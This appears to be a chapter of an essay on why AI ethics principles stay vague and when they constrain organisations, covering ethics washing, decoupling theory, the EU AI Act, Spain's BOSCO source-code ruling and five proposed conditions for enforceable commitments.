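Vague words let people sign the same text while disagreeing about what it means. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. His *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007) describes two kinds. People may agree on an abstract formula, such as freedom of speech, or on a particular rule or practice. He considers the first kind crucial for writing constitutions and the second crucial for living under them. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online glossary, gives racial equality as an example of the first kind, because people who favour it disagree about affirmative action.

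"Trustworthy AI" is an abstract formula that both company lobbyists and ethicists on the EU's expert group could endorse. The ban on fake intimate images, by contrast, is an agreement on a particular rule. One legislator may have voted for it to protect dignity and another to protect privacy, and they did not have to agree on which reason was right.

Sunstein's theory explains why drafters use vague values, but it gives them little reason to stop there. His original article, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), emphasises that people who disagree about an abstraction can often agree on the result in a concrete case. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) recommends something similar for AI policy. It suggests that researchers who worry about present harms and those who worry about the distant future cooperate on selected projects without resolving their differences. For example,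 both groups might support outside testing of new models.

Drafters also want room for cases they cannot foresee. In 2019, hardly anyone would have thought to list an app that undresses people in photographs, or a travel agency's chatbot that invents refund rules. But "dignity" was broad enough that legislators could still use it to justify a ban seven years later.

One reason values stay vague is that a specific text would require somebody to change a product, pay for tests or admit to falling short. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, observes that developers give up nothing by signing a code without enforceable obligations and can improve their reputation at once. Agreement of this kind spreads easily. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found transparency in 73 of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI and justice or fairness in 68, but the guidelines differed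 substantially on what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to carry them out.

The wording of a policy document usually doesn't show why its drafters left a value vague. They might write "AI should be fair" because they couldn't agree on anything more specific, because they wanted to leave room for future cases, or because they wanted to avoid a firm commitment. What happens after publication is better evidence of their reasons.

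### Ethics in place of regulation

The literature on ethics washing starts from the suspicion that companies promote ethics to avoid legislation. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes the result as ethics becoming a reputational asset instead of a binding constraint. A company publishes its values, but its product plans and release dates determine what it does.

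In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) describes a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. She took no responsibility for the company's receiving the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and blamed the British government instead. Wagner argues that an organisation can use a promise to go beyond the law as an excuse for ignoring it.

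Wagner also worried about the European Commission, which was then planning ethics guidelines based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter was already binding, so he asked why the Commission did not simply call for its implementation. He feared that the guidelines would turn rights into "potential fundamental rights", which nobody could claim in court. The Commission had threatened stricter rules without saying when it would introduce them, so he expected it to act only after companies had violated these rights often and in public.

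The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who lost the dispute over red lines in the expert group, told university leaders in Paris that companies had created an industry of ethics washing to delay or avoid regulation, Times Higher Education reported. In a newspaper article quoted by Haggstrom (2019), Metzinger wrote that industry cultivates ethical debates "to buy time".

If vague values serve mainly to legitimise, companies that publish principles should oppose binding rules, and governments that endorse principles should be slow to legislate. The European evidence is mixed on both. *Towards a Human Rights-Based Approach to Ethical AI Governance in Europe* (2024) cites research by Paul de Laat, who found ten companies in Europe and the United States that formally supported legislation on high-risk AI. But it also reports that a trade association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association,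 warned of "potentially disastrous consequences for the European economy" after the 2023 amendments to the draft AI Act. Companies can support regulation in general, as they can support fairness in general, without committing themselves to much.

The Commission proposed the AI Act two years after the guidelines. If Smuha's account of why it changed course is right, it did not wait for the wave of public violations that Wagner expected to come first. Metzinger had partly predicted this. In the article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he wrote that, realistically, only the next Commission could draw up convincing red lines, and that Commission proposed bans in 2021. Ethics did not prevent regulation in the EU, but it may have delayed it. Nobody can know what the Commission would have proposed in 2019 without an expert group to wait for.

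### Principles without enforcement

The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, who later co-wrote the criticism that the EU confuses trustworthiness with acceptable risk, makes a different argument. It does not depend on anyone's bad faith. The expert group's four ethical principles closely resemble the classic principles of medical ethics, and Mittelstadt asks why those work in hospitals. His answer is that medicine has four things that AI development lacks:

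- a common aim, the patient's health, and a legal duty to put the patient's interests first
- a long professional history, with detailed accounts of what a good doctor does
- tested ways to turn principles into daily practice, such as ethics committees
- legal and professional accountability, including the loss of one's licence

A professional society can expel an engineer for unethical work, but the engineer can keep doing the same job. Each company can also define "fairness" or "dignity" to suit itself. Mittelstadt calls these essentially contested concepts, meaning that people can reasonably and sincerely interpret them in conflicting ways. Agreement on the word hides the disagreement until somebody tries to apply the word.

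His best evidence comes from outside AI, from a meta-analysis of research on codes of conduct in which merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect only where organisations actively enforced them and made them part of their culture. The experiment with the ACM's code, which left developers' answers unchanged, fits this finding.

Mittelstadt also writes that AI ethics principles would count as a success if they led to a unified regulatory framework with clear fiduciary duties towards users and the people whose data a system processes. A fiduciary duty is an obligation to act in someone else's interest, as a doctor must for a patient. He thought stronger legal accountability was unlikely in the near term, but the Commission proposed it within two years. By his standard, though, the AI Act is only a partial success. The vendor of a hiring tool, for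 example, has to reduce the risks to applicants but does not have to put their interests before its customers' or its own.

In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, Munn (2022) calls ethical principles for AI meaningless, isolated and toothless. He considers them meaningless because a term such as "sustainability" can fit almost any activity, including oil and gas extraction, and isolated because developers learn and work in places that mostly ignore ethics. To show that they are toothless, he points to the advisory council that Google announced in 2019 to review its AI projects, which had no power to stop any of them. He also cites interviews by Vakkuri and colleagues at five companies, in which all the participants agreed that ethics was important but said that their development practices did not take it into account.

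"The Uselessness of AI Ethics" by Munn argues that principles are a dangerous distraction because they use up money and staff that could go to something better, such as auditing. This claim is more serious than the one in the title, which a single product that changed because of a principle would refute. Microsoft's withdrawal of emotion recognition is probably one such case. Testing the claim about distraction would require finding out how organisations that never wrote any principles spent the money instead. If they spent no more on audits than the others, then the principles took little away from auditing beyond the time spent writing them.

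### Policies that leave the work unchanged

In 1977, long before anyone wrote principles for AI, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them, and then keep these structures separate from the daily work. They called this decoupling. A software company might appoint an ethics board because investors and customers like to see one, while its engineers release products on the same schedule as before. Managers avoid inspecting the gap closely because they would then have to close it or admit to it.

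*Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing* (2026) uses this theory to explain why companies overstate their AI capabilities. Investors and lenders often know little about the technology, so they judge a company by its visible claims. Exaggerated claims can attract money, and their legal consequences are still unclear. The paper covers claims about capability rather than ethics, but a bank is no better able to check whether a borrower's fairness policy changes its software.

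*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) notes that hierarchy and performance pressure can push ethical concerns aside without any explicit suppression, so decoupling can happen without anyone ordering it. The decoupling theory would be weakened if companies with ethics boards went on to delay or cancel more products than similar companies without them. The interview studies of company staff cannot establish whether they do.

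Lauren Edelman, who studied American employers after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, found that organisations can help decide what even a binding law requires of them. The Act prohibited discrimination but didn't specify in detail what employers had to do. Employers responded with equal opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers came to regard these as compliance, and over time many judges accepted them as evidence of fair treatment without looking hard at whether they worked.

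The AI Act gives providers similar opportunities through terms such as "appropriate" accuracy and "effective" oversight. A vendor may have an excellent quality management system and a hiring tool that treats older applicants badly. Edelman's theory suggests that an inspector will tend to accept the management system as proof that the tool is fair. If authorities instead fine companies with good paperwork because their tools give bad results, that will be evidence against applying her theory to the Act. This can't be properly tested until the duties for hiring tools take effect.

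### Two defences of ethics

In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, the legal scholar Elettra Bietti (2020) accepts that ethics washing exists but objects to "ethics bashing". She argues that critics have started to equate moral philosophy with a company's ethics board or public relations, and that they also present it as an alternative to politics or as an academic exercise detached from practice. She sees ethics as a form of inquiry that helps people compare policies, including corporate self-regulation.

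She is right that the critics need ethics themselves. When a hiring tool passes one test of fairness and fails another, a lawyer can look up which test the law requires, but only moral argument can show whether that test is the right one. Her defence is of ethics as an activity, though, so it doesn't justify giving a company credit for publishing a page of values.

The philosopher Björn Lundgren defends the guidelines in a reply to Munn. He accuses Munn of picking weak examples and cites a set of guidelines with more than 70 detailed requirements. He also thinks some vagueness is unavoidable, because sensible measures of fairness can conflict and the best choice depends on the setting. A guideline can therefore name fairness as a general value without specifying a measure, provided that it requires developers to choose one, apply it and disclose their choice.

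This is a good answer to the charge that vague principles are meaningless. Lundgren is less convincing on how easily people can tell whether they have met a requirement. For example, he believes a reasonable person can judge whether developers have met the requirement to inform people about a system's limits in a clear and understandable manner. But many students in the experiment with the eye-screening device claimed to have followed such instructions when they plainly had not.

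Lundgren agrees that guidelines are toothless by themselves, but says other institutions should enforce them. He mentions the CE mark as a scheme in which companies certify themselves. That example supports his critics' case at least as much as his own, because authorities back the CE mark with inspections and fines.

### Commitments that others can use

In 2001 the political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig described how a public commitment can trap the people who made it, which he called rhetorical entrapment. Some EU member states expected to lose money or influence if poorer countries from central and eastern Europe joined. But for decades the members had presented the EU as a community of all European democracies, and supporters of enlargement kept reminding them of this. The reluctant governments could not refuse without looking insincere, so they gave way.

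Entrapment requires someone who cites the commitment and an audience whose opinion matters to whoever made it. The code of practice for general-purpose models is a possible case in AI policy. Critics cited the Act against the drafters' weaker treatment of discrimination, and the final code partly reversed the weakening, but the drafters never explained how much the criticism influenced them. A government that broke its commitment after a public reminder and lost nothing by it would be evidence against the theory. The theory does not apply to a government that never made the commitment, so President Trump had no reason to be embarrassed when he repealed President Biden's promises.

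Soft law can also become a draft for binding law. Grozdanovski sees an "ethics-first-law-second" pattern in the EU, where Parliament asked the Commission in October 2020, between the guidelines and the draft Act, to propose a law on the ethical aspects of AI. The guidelines supplied much of the Act's vocabulary, though the order of events doesn't prove that they caused it. A lobbyist who had praised transparency and human oversight in 2019 could not easily reject them in 2021.

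Courts provide the third way. Pavlidis reads Article 1 of the AI Act, which mentions fundamental rights, as a guide to interpreting every later article. He cites the *Digital Rights Ireland* judgment of 2014, in which the EU Court of Justice assessed the mass storage of people's communications data against the Charter. The court held that such a broad interference with privacy had to be strictly necessary and proportionate, and annulled the EU law in question. "Privacy" is about as abstract in the Charter as in the OECD Principles, but people can rely on the Charter in court, and the court can strike down a law that violates it.

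*Towards a Human Rights-Based Approach* is more cautious about the AI Act. It points out that the EU has limited powers over fundamental rights, which national constitutions also protect, so the Act's commitment to these rights does not guarantee their enforcement. It suggests that judges interpret the Act in the light of the EU's founding values, beginning with human dignity. However, like recitals, these values can only help judges interpret provisions that already exist.

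### The BOSCO judgment

A Spanish case shows how a value can decide a dispute about an automated system. Spain offers a discount on electricity bills to people who need it, and a program called BOSCO checks whether applicants qualify. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, asked for the program's source code. A lower court ruled against Civio, but Spain's Supreme Court ruled in its favour on 11 September 2025 (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*, 2025).

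The court was interpreting Spain's 2013 transparency law, which gives people access to public information but allows exceptions for interests such as intellectual property and public security. The judges had to weigh these interests against the reasons for disclosure. They could not decide the case on the word "transparency" alone, because the same law protects secrecy.

The deciding factor was how the program was used. The court reasoned that when a public body uses software to decide on social rights, citizens need enough information to understand how it works. They must also be able to check whether it follows the rules it is supposed to apply, which can sometimes require the source code. The court did not accept that disclosure would endanger security or privacy. According to Civio (2025), the judgment mentions Spain's Covid contact-tracing app as a case in which openness helped people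 find and correct faults. The judges also agreed that the rules in a program are separate from the applicants' personal data.

Edelman's theory suggests that the judges would defer more to the government than they did. They could have accepted its assurance that the program applied the law correctly, but they wanted outsiders to be able to verify this. BOSCO appears to apply fixed rules, so it may not count as AI under the AI Act. The value still applied to it, although the more detailed law may not.

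Wisner Glusko (2025), in *El impacto del Caso Bosco*, thinks the Bosco judgment consolidates algorithmic transparency where vulnerable people claim social rights. Tahirí Moreno (2025), in *La transparencia algorítmica en la Administración Pública*, also regards it as a precedent, but thinks the court followed the usual method of weighing interests and reading the exceptions narrowly. He adds that the court misunderstood an elementary fact about access to the code. The court held only that disclosure may be necessary in some cases, and the next claimant will have to go through the same weighing, so Civio's claim that the ruling now applies to any algorithm of this kind is too broad.

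A few weeks earlier, another Spanish court had ordered the company Foundever to inform its workers' representatives about the algorithms that organise shifts and breaks. In both disputes, someone outside the organisation had standing to demand the information. If Civio could have cited only the OECD's principle of transparency, the ministry could have refused to release the code.

### Both effects at once

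A value can legitimise and constrain at the same time. *How empty is Trustworthy AI?* (Stamboliev and Christiaens, 2024) analyses the expert group's guidelines using the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's concept of an "empty signifier", a term open enough for different groups to attach their own hopes to it. They argue that "trustworthy AI" brought industry, ethicists and regulators together in this way, which made a common regulatory framework easier to build but also subordinated the ethicists' concerns to those of industry. They are therefore critical overall, but do not call the EU's effort pointless.

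Suppose the vendor of a hiring tool endorsed the guidelines in 2020 and printed the seven requirements in its brochure. The endorsement won it customers, but the vendor did not change the software. In 2028 an equality body uses the AI Act, which grew out of the same guidelines, to obtain the vendor's bias analysis and finds that the tool disadvantages women. The guidelines thus helped the vendor sell the tool and later, through the Act, helped the equality body find its bias.

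The wording of a value affects how much it can constrain. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* notes that companies tend to favour terms such as "safety", "trust" and "responsibility" over openly political language about justice. In the article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Metzinger called "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense, arguing that only people can be trustworthy and that reliable AI will just make an unethical company more effective. His objection applies more to the phrase than to the Act, which places its duties on companies and public bodies.

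### Five conditions for constraint

Wagner proposed six minimum criteria for telling serious ethical commitments from empty ones:

- outsiders take part early and regularly
- an independent body outside the organisation can exercise oversight
- the organisation explains its decisions
- it can justify its choice of values
- ethics does not replace fundamental or human rights
- the text says what happens if a commitment conflicts with the law

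These are useful for judging a document, but an organisation could meet most of them without changing a product. The cases suggest five conditions that are more closely tied to what organisations do.

1. The text names who has the duty. When a US order on AI failed to make clear which agencies it covered, outsiders could not tell whether a missing plan was a breach.
2. Someone can check an indicator, such as the selection rates in a hiring audit.
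3. Somebody outside the organisation is entitled to complain, and knows enough to do so. New York's applicants could complain about hiring software, but rarely knew that an employer had used it.
4. A breach has a consequence, such as a fine, a court order or the loss of the right to use the system.
5. Changes to the commitment are public, so that nobody can drop it quietly.

The more of these conditions a value meets, the more it can be expected to change what organisations do when compliance is expensive. The conditions are not strictly necessary, since Microsoft withdrew emotion recognition under an internal standard that no outsider could enforce. Organisations that want to act do not need the threat of a sanction, so the conditions matter for those that do not want to.

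Dignity, in the ban on fake intimate images, meets all five on paper. Environmental well-being, in voluntary codes, meets hardly any.

| Condition | Dignity, in the ban on fake intimate images | Environmental well-being, in voluntary codes |
|---|---|---|
| Named duty-holder | Providers and deployers | No company; the AI Office and member states must encourage codes |
| Checkable indicator | An identifiable person, listed body parts, explicit consent | Whatever measure a code happens to include |
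| Someone entitled to complain | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach | Nobody, under the Act |
| Sanction | Up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover | None, under the Act |
| Public record of changes | The EU must publish any amendment | A company may leave a code without announcing it |

The contrast is slightly overstated. Operators of offshore sites may ignore the ban, so the sanction may not work in practice. On the environmental side, the binding duty to document the energy use of general-purpose models meets at least the first two conditions.

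If the five conditions are enough, nudification services within reach of European authorities should disappear or add effective safeguards over the next few years, while offshore services change much less. If the reachable services carry on despite investigations and fines, the conditions are not enough. For energy, the prediction is that companies that join a voluntary code will not cut their consumption per query faster than companies that stay out. A fall in consumption alone would be weak evidence that the code works, because electricity is expensive and every provider has a reason to save it. Outsiders cannot currently compare the two groups because providers do not have to publish their energy figures.
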